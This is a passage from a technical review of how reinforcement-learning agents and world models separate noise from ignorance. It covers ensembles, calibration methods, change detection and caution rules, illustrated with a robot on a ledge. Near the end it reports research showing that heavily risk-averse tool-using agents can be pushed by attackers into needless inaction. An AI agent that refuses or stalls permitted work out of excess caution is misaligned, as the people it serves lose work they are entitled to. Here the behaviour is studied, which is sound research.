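The model therefore predicts a lot of noise but assigns almost no probability to the disaster. It also predicts many moderate losses that never happen.

Whether this matters depends on the caution rule. A rule that deducts one standard deviation subtracts 10 points, which is more than enough to make the robot avoid the action, but a rule that forbids any action with more than a 0.1% chance of losing 50 points lets the robot go ahead. Collecting more data won't help. After a million tries, every member of an ensemble will give nearly the same average and variance, so the epistemic estimate will be close to zero. That is correct for the average and variance, but the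 mistake is in the shape of the curve, which neither uncertainty estimate measures.

### Hidden inputs

Stefan Depeweg and colleagues proposed a more flexible model in 2018. Besides the state and action, their network receives a random hidden input, or *latent variable*, which is drawn afresh for each record and could stand for an unseen gust. The network can represent the disaster by learning to map 1% of the hidden inputs to a loss of 100 points and the rest to a gain of 1.

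The method also represents uncertainty about the network's weights, using an approximate posterior. Each set of weights drawn from this posterior serves as one candidate model in the variance formula given earlier. For each model, the engineer holds the weights fixed, feeds in many hidden inputs, and measures the variance of the outcomes. The average of these variances across models is the aleatoric estimate, and subtracting it from the total variance gives the epistemic estimate.

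The scatter can be a variance or an *entropy*, which measures in bits how hard an outcome is to guess. Shyam and colleagues use the entropy version of this subtraction to measure novelty when states are discrete. But entropy doesn't measure how bad the outcomes are, which is a serious drawback for caution. The rare disaster has an entropy of 0.08 bits, while a coin toss that earns either 1 or 2 points has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the disaster never happens or that it happens 2% of the time. Its epistemic uncertainty is then only about 0.01 bits, even though the action earns 1 point on average in the first case and loses 1 in the second.

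The difficulties of the previous section remain with hidden inputs, because the estimate of epistemic uncertainty still depends on how well the engineer approximates the posterior. If every plausible set of weights makes the same mistake about the shortcut, the subtraction gives zero epistemic uncertainty.

### Learning the whole distribution of returns

*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* separates the two kinds of uncertainty in the return itself. Its networks learn a list of *quantiles*, which are the values that certain fractions of returns fall below. Two networks, each anchored to its own random weights, serve as two draws from the posterior. Suppose they predict these four quantiles for a walk:

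| | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Network B | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

The epistemic estimate is half the average squared difference between the networks. Every difference here is 2 points, so the estimate is 2. The aleatoric estimate is the covariance of the two lists, which measures how far they spread out together, and here it is 9. Averaging the variances within each list, 13 for network A and 9 for network B, would give 11. This is 2 too high because each network's own errors also spread out its quantiles. Errors that the networks don't share tend to cancel in the covariance.

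The researchers tested this on a windy cliff, using a caution rule that deducted half the aleatoric standard deviation. Agents that ignored risk kept walking along the ledge and falling. Both cautious agents learned the safe path. The one that estimated noise from a single list overestimated it, took longer to find the safe path and fell more often before finding it. The one that used the covariance fell least.

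But both cautious agents used epistemic uncertainty to explore and deducted points only for noise. The falls therefore show the value of a good noise estimate, but not whether a low epistemic estimate could lead a robot onto an unfamiliar ledge.

The first version of *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains another limit. Both networks train on the same fixed targets, so their disagreement reflects ignorance about the current step but not about later ones. A robot two squares from the ledge might therefore have a low uncertainty estimate for a move that commits it to the ledge. A further calculation, not included in the basic method, can pass uncertainty back from later steps to earlier ones.

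The number of quantiles also matters. With 50 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest marks the worst 2% of returns. In the rare disaster, only the worst 1% are losses, so all 50 quantiles should equal 1. The two networks can learn these values perfectly, agree completely, and predict a gain of 1 point with no noise. With 200 quantiles, the lowest two should equal −100, which gives the correct average of −0.01. An engineer who worries about events with a probability of one in 500, like the falls on the shortcut, needs at least 500 quantiles to represent them and enough falls in the log to learn from.

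### Four requirements

Charpentier and colleagues began with what separate estimates should do for a reinforcement learning agent. They set four requirements:

- With more training in one environment, the agent should become more epistemically confident there.
- An agent that explores by sampling from its epistemic uncertainty should learn from less data than one that samples from its aleatoric uncertainty.
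- Epistemic uncertainty should be higher in environments very different from the training environment.
- In new environments, an agent that samples from its epistemic uncertainty should earn more than one that samples from its aleatoric uncertainty.

They tested four estimators on balancing a pole, swinging up a jointed arm and landing a spacecraft. The estimators were dropout, an ensemble, an evidential network, and Gaussian processes fitted to features learned by a network. The Gaussian processes don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but with the other three, sampling from epistemic uncertainty was clearly better, both for learning and for coping with disturbances. This is good evidence that the two uncertainty estimates contain different information, at least for choosing what to try.

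The four methods were less consistent as warnings. When pure random noise replaced the states, the evidential network and the Gaussian processes gave much higher epistemic uncertainty, as they should, but dropout and the ensemble detected the change poorly. Disturbed actions were the hardest case for all four, and none offers a guarantee there.

None of the requirements covers an action the agent has rarely tried in a familiar state, so an estimator that counted only visits to states could still meet the first and third. The evidential network is more promising because it estimates how densely the data cover a state separately for each action. But this density doesn't reflect how many tries there were, only where they were. Unless the engineer scales it by the number of tries, 250 tries packed together at the edge can look like strong evidence.

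### When a model's mistakes look like noise

A two-output network has no way to distinguish scatter in the outcomes from a mistake in its own average. Suppose the true average on some stretch of ledge is 2, with a noise variance of 1, but the network predicts 4. The outcomes then lie further from the prediction than from the true average, and the best-fitting variance is

v = noise variance + (error in the mean)² = 1 + 2² = 5

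If all the members of an ensemble make the same mistake, their predictions agree. The ensemble therefore attributes a variance of 5 to noise and almost none to ignorance, and a rule that penalizes only epistemic uncertainty lets the robot keep walking.

A model's expected squared error comes from noise, variance and bias. The *variance* is how much the prediction would change with a different dataset or training run. The *bias* is how far the average of those predictions lies from the truth. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) bases its case against current estimators on this decomposition. Bias is ignorance in the ordinary sense, since a better model or better data could remove it, but ensembles and similar methods can't detect it because they measure only how predictions vary. Engineers also introduce bias on purpose. Techniques that prevent overfitting make a network's predictions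 smoother and more stable, which reduces the variance but increases the bias.

The researchers demonstrated the problem on an artificial task with a single input between 0 and 1. Below 0.4, the true curve swings up and down more than seven times, with almost no noise. Above 0.4, the curve is simple but the noise is strong. A good estimator should therefore attribute its uncertainty to ignorance below 0.4 and to noise above it.

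The experiment compared an ensemble of ten networks with a *reference distribution* of 200 networks. The 200 came from drawing 20 new datasets from the same source and training ten networks with different starting weights on each. Their spread includes the effects of both the data and the starting weights. The ensemble's members all shared one dataset, so their disagreement could reflect only the training procedure.

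On the left, where there was hardly any noise, the networks smoothed over the swings. The ensemble attributed the resulting errors to noise, and its epistemic estimate stayed low. More data made it more confident there but didn't correct the noise estimate. The table shows averages over the whole task for several estimators.

| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 points | Epistemic variance, 500 points | Average bias, 100 points | Average bias, 500 points |
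|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

With 100 points, the deep ensemble's epistemic variance was about a sixth of the reference value, which itself leaves out bias. The bootstrap ensemble did no better, although resampling is meant to imitate new datasets. The methods in the last two rows, which approximate a full posterior, greatly overestimated the variance. Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to the methods' failure to learn the curve. Underestimation isn't universal, but it affected the methods that engineers use most. The researchers found the same problems in a large real-world taxi dataset,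 where they built the reference by training 500 networks on separate portions of it.

The training formula can make such mistakes last because it divides each squared error by the predicted variance. On a square where the network predicts a variance of 25, a given error pulls on the predicted mean only a hundredth as hard as on a square with a variance of 0.25. Where the predicted noise is high, the fit can therefore stay poor, which keeps the predicted noise high. Maximilian Seitzer and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2022 and proposed weighting each record by a power of its predicted variance, which partly or fully offsets the division. Jiménez and colleagues point out that this can help the network find a better mean, but wherever the mean stays wrong, the predicted variance still includes the squared error.

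Jiménez and colleagues advise engineers to check for bias separately on held-out data, to compare several estimators, and to treat an epistemic estimate as a lower bound. A lower bound is a problem for a caution rule like MOPO's, whose guarantee requires an upper bound on the model's error.

It also suggests a reason to hesitate before removing noise from the penalty. In the ledge example, the total variance is still about 5, because the mistake has only moved from one part of it to the other. A rule that deducts the total standard deviation takes off 2.2 points, and MOPO's original penalty, which includes predicted noise, would have a similar effect. These rules keep the robot away from some windy ledges that it has learned well, but they also protect it from mistakes that its networks share, at least where the log contains enough outcomes to reveal them.

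### Two numbers that rise and fall together

Using separate formulas for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty doesn't guarantee that the two estimates carry different information. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, discuss a large comparison by Bálint Mucsányi and colleagues, who computed both estimates with methods ranging from deep ensembles to evidential networks. The rank correlations between the two were between 0.8 and 0.999, where 1 means that both estimates put the inputs in exactly the same order. The aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar images about as well as the epistemic ones did, and the two were also about equally good at predicting where human labellers disagreed.

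A high correlation doesn't prove that either estimate is wrong. Blurred photographs may also be unusual ones, in which case noise and ignorance do go together. But the distinction matters most for a robot when the estimates should differ, as with a windy path it has walked thousands of times and a calm shortcut it has never tried. If both estimates rank the windy path higher, the epistemic one isn't measuring ignorance correctly. The comparison used image classifiers, so it doesn't show how often this happens with actions. Charpentier and colleagues' results suggest that the two estimates can still lead to different behaviour in control tasks.

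Kirchhof and colleagues trace some of the trouble to conflicting definitions. Suppose a robot has narrowed its models of an untried bridge to two, one in which the bridge always holds and one in which it always collapses. Its epistemic uncertainty is as high as it can be if the term means disagreement between plausible models, but almost at its minimum if the term means the number of models still plausible. The definitions also differ on bias, the error that comes from using an overly simple model, though the robot on the ledge should be equally careful whichever definition is used. Some researchers call bias aleatoric because more data won't remove it while the engineer keeps that model, while others call it epistemic because a better model would remove it.

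In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that two categories are too few. They distinguish the uncertainty in a model's predictions, the part of that uncertainty that new data would remove, the scatter in the real outcomes, and the accuracy of the predictions. A model can be very certain and still very inaccurate, and only comparing its predictions with real outcomes can reveal the inaccuracy.

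They also show that how much uncertainty is reducible depends on how the agent gathers data. They define the reducible part as the agent's current uncertainty minus what is expected to remain after it collects unlimited data under a particular policy. If the robot's policy never takes the shortcut, unlimited data may leave its uncertainty about the loose stones there unchanged. That uncertainty then counts as irreducible, even though a few careful tests could remove most of it. An engineer who equates "irreducible" with "noise" would leave this uncertainty out of the penalty.

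Their alternative defines uncertainty in terms of the decision, as the loss the agent expects even if it makes the best choice its beliefs allow. Suppose the detour is worth 4 points and the ledge is equally likely to be worth 3 or 1. The robot gains nothing by finding out which, because it would take the detour either way. If the ledge is equally likely to be worth 6 or 0, the robot still takes the detour for now, but knowing the answer would raise its expected score from 4 to 5. This definition makes clear what the uncertainty estimate is for, but the estimate can still be wrong because it is calculated from the agent's own beliefs. A robot that wrongly believes the ledge is worth exactly 6 will expect no gain from learning more.

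### Trusting a prediction locally

Two methods from 2026 try to make separate estimates of noise and ignorance more trustworthy by checking them against outcomes. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) argues that an estimator's numbers can be trusted locally if they pass a test called *epistemic calibration*, even though bias prevents the estimator from capturing all epistemic uncertainty.

To apply the test, an engineer groups all the cases where the models give the same set of predictions. Suppose five models predict a 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 30% chance of a fall. Their average is 20%, and their variance is 0.008. The estimator is epistemically calibrated if, in every group, the share of cases that end in a fall equals the models' average prediction, which is 20% in this example. Equivalently, the models' variance must equal their average squared distance from the true rate in every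 group. If the true rate in this example is 40%, the average squared distance is 0.048. That exceeds the variance by 0.04, which is the square of the 20-point error in the average.

Hoarau proves that when the condition holds, the spread adds no information about the outcome beyond the average. If two groups of actions have the same average prediction, they have the same fall rate, however much the models disagree. A robot that aims only to maximize its average result would then have no reason to deduct extra points for disagreement, like the robot with the uniform prior, whose average already allowed for falls it hadn't seen.

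This guarantee applies to groups, not to individual actions. Suppose the shortcut causes a fall 40% of the time and makes up 2.5% of the cases, while the other actions are safe, so the overall fall rate is 1%. An ensemble whose members all predict 1% for every action has no disagreement and passes the test perfectly, but it underestimates the shortcut's risk by a factor of 40. In general, the spread cancels out of the comparison, so the test can detect only errors in a group's average.

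Hoarau also gives a way to measure the calibration error, and proves that the measurement approaches the true error with unlimited data, models and groups, if the relevant functions are smooth enough. The method applies to yes-or-no outcomes, and the number of possible groups grows quickly with the size of the ensemble. In a test with random forests, which combine many decision trees, the calibration error rose almost tenfold as Hoarau added noise. It fell from 0.07 with ten training examples to 0.007 with more than fifty. Dropout did well on a set of everyday photographs, but an estimator can pass this test with the wrong spread, so the result is consistent with the earlier finding that dropout's spread may not shrink with more data.

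### Adjusting both parts at once

*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) corrects the estimates of noise and ignorance instead of only testing them. Ordinary calibration makes all of a classifier's predictions more confident or less confident together, so it can't fix an ensemble that overestimates noise and underestimates ignorance. Heiss and colleagues say that too much regularization (techniques that prevent overfitting) usually has this effect. This agrees with what Jiménez and colleagues found.

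JUCAL adjusts two constants. One makes every member's predictions more or less extreme, which mainly changes the aleatoric part. The other moves the members' predictions closer to or further from their average, which changes the epistemic part. Both work on *log-odds*, a scale on which 0 means a 50% chance and −3 means about 5%. Suppose three members give a fall log-odds of −4, −3 and −2. These are probabilities of 2%, 5% and 12%, which average 6%. If JUCAL triples each member's distance from the average log-odds of −3, the log-odds become −6, −3 and 0. The probabilities are then 0.2%, 5% and 50%, which average 18%.

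The method chooses the pair of constants that gives the highest probability to the outcomes in a held-out dataset. On twelve text-classification datasets, it improved this measure on new data by up to 15% compared with the best earlier calibration methods. Heiss and colleagues also used six tasks to compare ensembles of 50 trained on all the data with those trained on a tenth of it. After adjustment, the ensembles trained on all the data had lower epistemic uncertainty on every task, but their aleatoric uncertainty was not consistently lower. More data should reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty, so this result suggests that a good correction can restore some of the separation between them.

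Heiss and colleagues offer evidence of better predictions but no guarantee that each part is correct. They assume that the held-out cases come from the same source as later ones, and they used large held-out sets. A robot's log is a harder case because the same two constants apply everywhere. The thousands of safe steps at the edge would largely determine them, and 250 tries of the shortcut may include no falls at all. If every member gives the shortcut the same low chance of a fall, their disagreement is zero, and multiplying it by a constant leaves it at zero.

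## Checking whether the estimator notices that the world has changed

Suppose the robot has walked the ledge a thousand times in dry weather, so its uncertainty about the ledge is low, as it should be. Overnight the ledge freezes, and the ice is too clear to show up on the robot's camera. When the robot considers the same step from the same square the next morning, it gets the same low uncertainty estimate.

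Once training ends, most of the estimators described so far compute their estimate from the state and the proposed action alone. If the ice changes neither input, it can't change the estimate, so a better ensemble wouldn't help.

### Unfamiliar inputs and changed dynamics

The probability of a logged transition is the product of two parts:

p(state, action, next state) = p(state, action) × p(next state | state, action)

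An *out-of-distribution input* is one that had a low p(state, action) in the training data, such as a kind of ledge the robot has never encountered. *Changed dynamics* alter p(next state | state, action), so the same step from the same square now leads somewhere else. Statisticians call the first covariate shift and the second concept shift. An estimator that mainly tracks how densely the data cover an input can detect covariate shift, but it cannot directly detect concept shift.

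Researchers in reinforcement learning make a similar distinction. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) reserve the term "out-of-distribution" for severe changes to the dynamics and treat sensor noise separately. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) applies the term both to states the agent met too rarely in training and to environments that follow different rules, but distinguishes between the two.

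A change in how the environment responds to actions often comes with a change in the states the agent visits. For example, a robot that slides on ice soon ends up in positions it has rarely been in. Its uncertainty estimate may then rise, but only after the robot has started sliding.

An agent has a better chance of noticing a change if its input includes recent history. For example, three camera frames might show the robot sliding further than its steps should carry it, which is evidence of ice. Experiments are needed to find out whether an ensemble uses such evidence.

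### Disagreement on a slippery floor

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested this in a simulated task where a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. In their model, a pretrained image network with frozen weights turns each video frame into a set of numbers, called features. A second network, the predictor, forecasts the features of the next frame. Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors on different samples of 4,000 runs and measured how much the forecasts differed.

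Each predictor receives the last three frames, the actions, and the pusher's position and velocity. It has to get everything about the block from the images. To measure errors in physical units, the researchers trained another network to convert features into the block's position in pixels. The block is 120 pixels wide.

They then ran 200 pairs of simulations for each kind of change. Both runs in a pair had the same starting state and actions, but the world changed partway through one of them. The predictors forecast one step ahead from real frames, so their inputs could contain evidence of the change. The table shows each quantity in the changed run as a multiple of its value in the unchanged run.

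| Change | Error in the block's position | Mismatch between forecast and actual features | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| High friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden 80-pixel shove | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the error nearly tripled while disagreement fell by about a quarter. The figures for the shove are from the moment it happened, before it could have appeared in the predictors' input. Two steps later, when their input included the displaced block, disagreement was down to 0.74. Disagreement rose most, to 1.13, after a change in lighting that did not affect the physics.

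This would make a very poor alarm. With the threshold set so that 5% of unchanged runs triggered it, only 2% of the slippery runs did.

Disagreement normally rose when the block moved more, and the block moved almost twice as far per step on the slippery floor, so movement alone should have increased disagreement. When Khan and Šiljak compared steps on which the block moved about equally far, disagreement fell in all five groups, by 14% to 45%. Disagreement also appeared to fall steadily as friction increased, but the same check showed that this was mostly because the block was moving less, so they didn't count it as evidence.

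### The motion that the predictors ignored

The frozen features contained evidence of the slippery floor. Given one set of frames from a slippery run and one from an ordinary run, a small classifier scored the slippery set higher 77% of the time. This is an AUROC of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector would give 1.

Khan and Šiljak then removed the motion from the predictors' input by replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one. On the slippery floor, the block had typically travelled 46 pixels over those three frames, so a predictor that used its motion should have done much worse without it. The three predictors' errors rose by only 2% to 3%. In the original, fully trained version of the model, the error fell by 2.5%.

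When the researchers instead swapped in earlier frames from a different run, errors rose by 6% to 65%, and disagreement by 24% to 28%. So the predictors used the earlier frames, but hardly used the block's motion between them.

A predictor could fit all of the training data without representing friction. On the ordinary floor, the block moves only while the pusher is touching it, so the current frame and the action nearly determine the next frame. Friction was also the same in every training run.

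Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble wouldn't solve the problem, because predictors that all ignore the motion can't disagree about it. Their argument is convincing for networks that differ only in their starting weights and data. It is less certain for an ensemble with fixed random priors, since a random network's output depends on its whole input, including the block's motion. Training would cancel that dependence for motion similar to what is in the log, but perhaps not for a block that keeps sliding. Khan and Šiljak say this still needs to be tested.

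Training on floors of varying slipperiness would probably fix this failure. The legged robot that Ashish Kumar and colleagues described in 2021 estimates friction, payload and terrain from about half a second of its own states and actions. This works because these conditions last long enough to affect the states it has just recorded. If friction changed at random on every step, those states would not help predict the next step, and a model could only learn the variation as noise.

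In familiar conditions, disagreement was a useful indicator of prediction error. Its rank correlation with the error in the block's predicted position one step ahead was 0.56, and it identified the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.80.

The ensemble was small and trained for only about 5% as many steps as the original model. Better predictors would disagree by different amounts, which could change the alarm rates. The paired comparisons are less vulnerable, because a uniform change in disagreement cancels out and the original model also ignored the motion. The experiment shows that disagreement can fall when the dynamics change, but it covered only one task and one type of model. The simulator had no random transitions or sensor noise, so the effect of environmental noise on disagreement remains untested here.

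### Simulated runs that drift back to familiar ground

A planner also needs uncertainty estimates many steps into a simulated run, where no real observation corrects the model. In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, the rank correlation between disagreement and error fell from 0.56 at the first simulated step to 0.22 by the fifteenth. Disagreement and error both grew with the number of steps, and when the researchers pooled all the steps, the step number ranked the errors as well as disagreement did.

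In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a different problem in recurrent world models, which update an internal summary of the past at every step. They tested two versions of the model used by Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from images. The four tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and controlling a simulated cheetah, hopper and walker. For each task, they trained five agents, each with an ensemble of five predictors.

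They started 50-step simulated runs from the states where each ensemble's disagreement was lowest and from those where it was highest. They then repeated the actions in the real simulator and measured how far the body positions in the two runs diverged. The discrepancy grew over the course of the run for both kinds of starting state. Disagreement stayed low in the runs that started low and quickly fell to the same level in the others.

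Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor, a tendency of the model's simulated states to move towards regions with plenty of training data. Suppose the robot stays 4 metres from the nearest familiar path, but the model halves the simulated robot's distance from that path at every step. After four steps, the simulated robot is 25 centimetres from the path and the model's error is 3.75 metres. If disagreement is proportional to the simulated distance from the path, it has fallen to a sixteenth of its starting value. A caution rule that penalizes disagreement therefore applies a smaller penalty as the model's error grows.

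The simulated runs also overestimated rewards. In these tasks, a trained agent's most familiar states tend to be ones where it is doing well, so a simulated run that drifts towards them looks more successful than a real one would be. An overestimated reward and a low uncertainty estimate could together lead a robot onto the ledge.

The evidence for the attractor comes from two-dimensional pictures of the models' internal states, and Berger and colleagues call it an observation rather than a definitive finding. Disagreement may also have fallen partly because of how they chose the starting states, since values picked for being extreme tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. That wouldn't explain why the error grew so much in runs where disagreement was low from the start.

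Khan and Šiljak did not reproduce the drift. In their model, disagreement rose roughly linearly over 50 simulated steps. Their predictors have a different design and work on frozen features, so both results may be right. An engineer would have to check which pattern a particular model follows.

### Testing on data from random actions

Forced exploration takes an agent off its usual route, where disagreement between predictors may no longer track their error. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026), five predictors used frozen image features to forecast the movements of a simulated cheetah. The rank correlation between their disagreement and their error was 0.678 on data from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, on data from random actions.

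A follow-up test varied the starting situations and the later actions separately. Disagreement predicted error less well as either one moved away from what the task policy would produce. An estimator that passed a test on the agent's normal behaviour could therefore become uninformative as soon as a random action or a gust moved the agent somewhere it would not normally go.

That is far from showing that forced exploration causes false confidence. Vakalis included the random actions in the evaluation data but didn't compare ensembles trained with and without them. Adding such data to the training log might well improve the estimates. A correlation near zero could also occur when disagreement is high everywhere, which would make an agent too cautious. The errors were in image features, so they don't show whether the predictors were wrong about anything dangerous.

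The result also varies between models. In two other families of world model, tested over a range of familiar and unfamiliar situations, the correlations were 0.776 and 0.417. Vakalis tried averaging disagreement with a score for distance from the training data, but this did not reliably help. It improved the result slightly in the first family and lowered the correlations in the other two to 0.756 and 0.388.

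### More data can make a worse alarm

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more general objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They studied image classifiers, whose uncertainty is about which of the known labels fits a picture, not whether the picture comes from a new source. A classifier trained on cats and dogs can confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog if the aeroplane happens to have a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs.

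Researchers tested several common uncertainty scores on 14 image models, setting each score's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, these thresholds also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images.

The objection also applies to epistemic uncertainty. As Li and colleagues gave a classifier more pictures of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, its posterior narrowed and it became worse at detecting pictures of anything else. Even if unlimited data reduced its epistemic uncertainty to zero, there would still be pictures unfamiliar to it.

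The same reasoning applies to the frozen ledge. After a million dry walks, the robot should be almost certain what happens on dry rock, but that certainty is not evidence that the rock is dry today. If wind or forced exploration helped the robot collect those walks, its low uncertainty is justified for dry rock but misleading on ice. Extra data can therefore lead to a dangerous action even though the posterior is correct under the model's assumption that the world stays the same.

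Dropping that assumption helps a little. A robot that allows for drift, as in the earlier example from Piray's work, always keeps some doubt, but it still can't tell an icy morning from a dry one.

### Comparing predictions with what happens

The main alternative is to check each prediction against the outcome. Haider and colleagues use an ensemble of five networks to predict the next state. After the agent acts, the system measures the difference between the predicted and actual states and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold set on ordinary data. *A Simple Way to Incorporate Novelty Detection in World Models* (2023) similarly compares the states a model imagined with those the agent then observed.

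Unlike disagreement, the mismatch between forecast and outcome can respond to a change that is invisible in the input. In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, the mismatch rose under all three physical changes in the table. When both signals were set to give false alarms in 5% of unchanged runs, the mismatch flagged 85% of the 80-pixel shoves, while disagreement flagged 6%.

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) tested how well three uncertainty methods detected altered physical parameters in some environments and corrupted observations in others. Ensembles performed best. This doesn't necessarily contradict Khan and Šiljak, since a change in gravity can quickly lead an agent into unfamiliar states, where an ensemble's predictions may well diverge.

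*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) compared prediction-error alarms in seven environments. The AUROC, averaged over four kinds of model, was between 0.92 and 0.96 for sensor faults, but only between 0.77 and 0.83 for changed dynamics such as wind, altered gravity or weaker engines. The harder changes to detect also tended to do more damage. A simulated spacecraft's score fell from its normal 214 points to between 124 and 186 with faulty sensors, and to between 81 and 118 with changed dynamics. False alarms occurred on roughly one in ten ordinary time steps.

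Checking one step at a time can also miss errors that persist. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a smudge on a camera lens, which causes a series of related errors instead of independent ones. Leading detectors failed to identify such disturbances. The researchers' method did better by computing statistics over a stretch of observations, such as how strongly each value depends on the ones before it.

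*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), the most recent comparison, tested eight detectors on nine faults in a simulated spacecraft landing, with 20 flights per fault. Each fault began at step 166, which left up to 334 steps to detect it. The table shows averages over the nine faults for four of the detectors.

| Detector | AUROC | Steps until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.87 | 272 |
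| Statistics of recent observations | 0.84 | 49 |
| Density of the training data | 0.73 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.72 | 132 |

Disagreement did much better than chance here, unlike on the slippery floor. Five of the nine faults altered the recorded observations directly, and the other four changed where the spacecraft went. As a result, many inputs became unfamiliar.

Prediction error was the best at ranking faulty steps above normal ones, but its alarm was the slowest of all eight. Its threshold was the highest error seen in held-out ordinary data, and many faulty steps had errors below it. A lower threshold would give earlier warnings and more false alarms.

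The fault that was hardest to detect changed the dynamics only when the spacecraft fired its main engine. Prediction error again had the best AUROC, 0.64, and its alarm did not go off in any of the 20 flights. Catching 95% of the faulty steps would have required flagging 88% of the normal ones.

Of the nine faults, that one is most like a ledge where only the shortcut has become dangerous. Detection could be even harder for the robot, because an action produces a prediction error only when the agent takes it. If the robot avoids the shortcut, ice there causes no prediction error, and the robot keeps its old, low uncertainty estimate until it next takes the shortcut.

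### The warning comes after the step

The agent can measure prediction error only after it acts, so some delay is unavoidable. Danesh and Fern point out that predicting further ahead adds to the delay, since an alarm based on predictions 10 steps ahead can't respond in fewer than 10 steps. But longer predictions helped them detect slow sensor drift, which hardly shows from one step to the next.

Environment noise can delay the detection of a change. Suppose ice makes the robot slide 50 centimetres further on each step than its model predicts. If wind normally scatters its steps with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, a single slide is five standard deviations from the prediction and is noticeable immediately. If the standard deviation is 50 centimetres, the robot needs about nine steps before the average error equals three standard errors, and at 1 metre it needs about 36.

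Some ways of scoring the error make this worse. The prediction-error detector in Mittag and colleagues' comparison draws many samples from the ensemble's predicted outcomes and uses only the distance from the real outcome to the nearest sample. If it draws 1,000 samples of how far the robot will move, the score after the 50-centimetre slide depends on the wind during training. A model that learned in light wind produces samples with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the nearest is typically about 18 centimetres from the real outcome. A model that learned in strong wind produces samples with a standard deviation of 50 centimetres, and the nearest is about a millimetre away, so the score is almost zero. The noisy training environment weakens the warning even though the model has learned the noise correctly. Averaging the errors over several steps, keeping their directions, would recover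 the evidence of the change.

A change in the risk of a rare disaster is harder to notice. If the ice raises the chance of a fall from one in 500 to one in 50 and changes nothing else, the robot's predictions remain accurate until it falls, which takes 50 tries on average. Prediction error can give an earlier warning only if the ice also has harmless, visible effects, such as small slips that don't end in a fall.

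An alarm also doesn't show whether the change is dangerous. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, found it difficult in practice to tell harmless novelty from harmful novelty. They add that a detector needs a fallback policy to take over when the alarm goes off. But if it goes off when a robot is halfway along an icy ledge, stopping, turning back and going on may all be dangerous. The robot would do better to test its footing on the same kind of rock before it reaches the drop.

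## Choosing a rule that turns uncertainty into caution

Two robots can have the same uncertainty estimates and still make opposite choices. Suppose five models predict average returns of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 for walking along a ledge, and each predicts a noise variance of 4. A detour is certain to return 0.8. The five predictions for the ledge have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.063, which is the epistemic standard deviation. The total standard deviation, which includes the noise, is about 2.

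| Caution rule | Value of the ledge | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average minus twice the epistemic standard deviation | 1.0 − 2 × 0.063 = 0.87 | Ledge |
| Average minus half the total standard deviation | 1.0 − 0.5 × 2.0 = 0.0 | Detour |

The epistemic rule guards against a wrong estimate of the average. If the ledge's true average is 0.5, the robot loses an average of 0.3 points per walk compared with the detour, and the losses add up. Noise tends to even out over many walks. If the true average is 1.0 and the noise follows a bell curve, a single walk has a 46% chance of returning less than the detour, but 1,000 walks have less than a 0.1% chance of returning less than 1,000 detours. The total rule therefore suits a robot for which even one bad walk is unacceptable, while any other robot gives up about 200 points over 1,000 trips by following it.

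The rules also respond differently to an epistemic estimate that is too low. With a noise variance of 4, the robot would need about 1,000 independent walks to justify a standard deviation of 0.063. If it has taken only four, the standard deviation should be about 1, and the epistemic rule should give the ledge a value of −1. Under the total rule, the robot declines the ledge either way, but only because the ledge is noisy. With a noise variance of 0.04 and the same five predictions, the total rule gives the ledge a value of about 0.90, and the robot walks. The total rule therefore gives little protection when the models share a mistake about a ledge with little noise.

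Too much caution does harm beyond the lost points. A robot that never walks the ledge can't discover that its estimate was too pessimistic. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) found that greater risk aversion in software agents that use tools made it easier for an attacker to induce needless inaction.

### Averaging, blocking and calling for help

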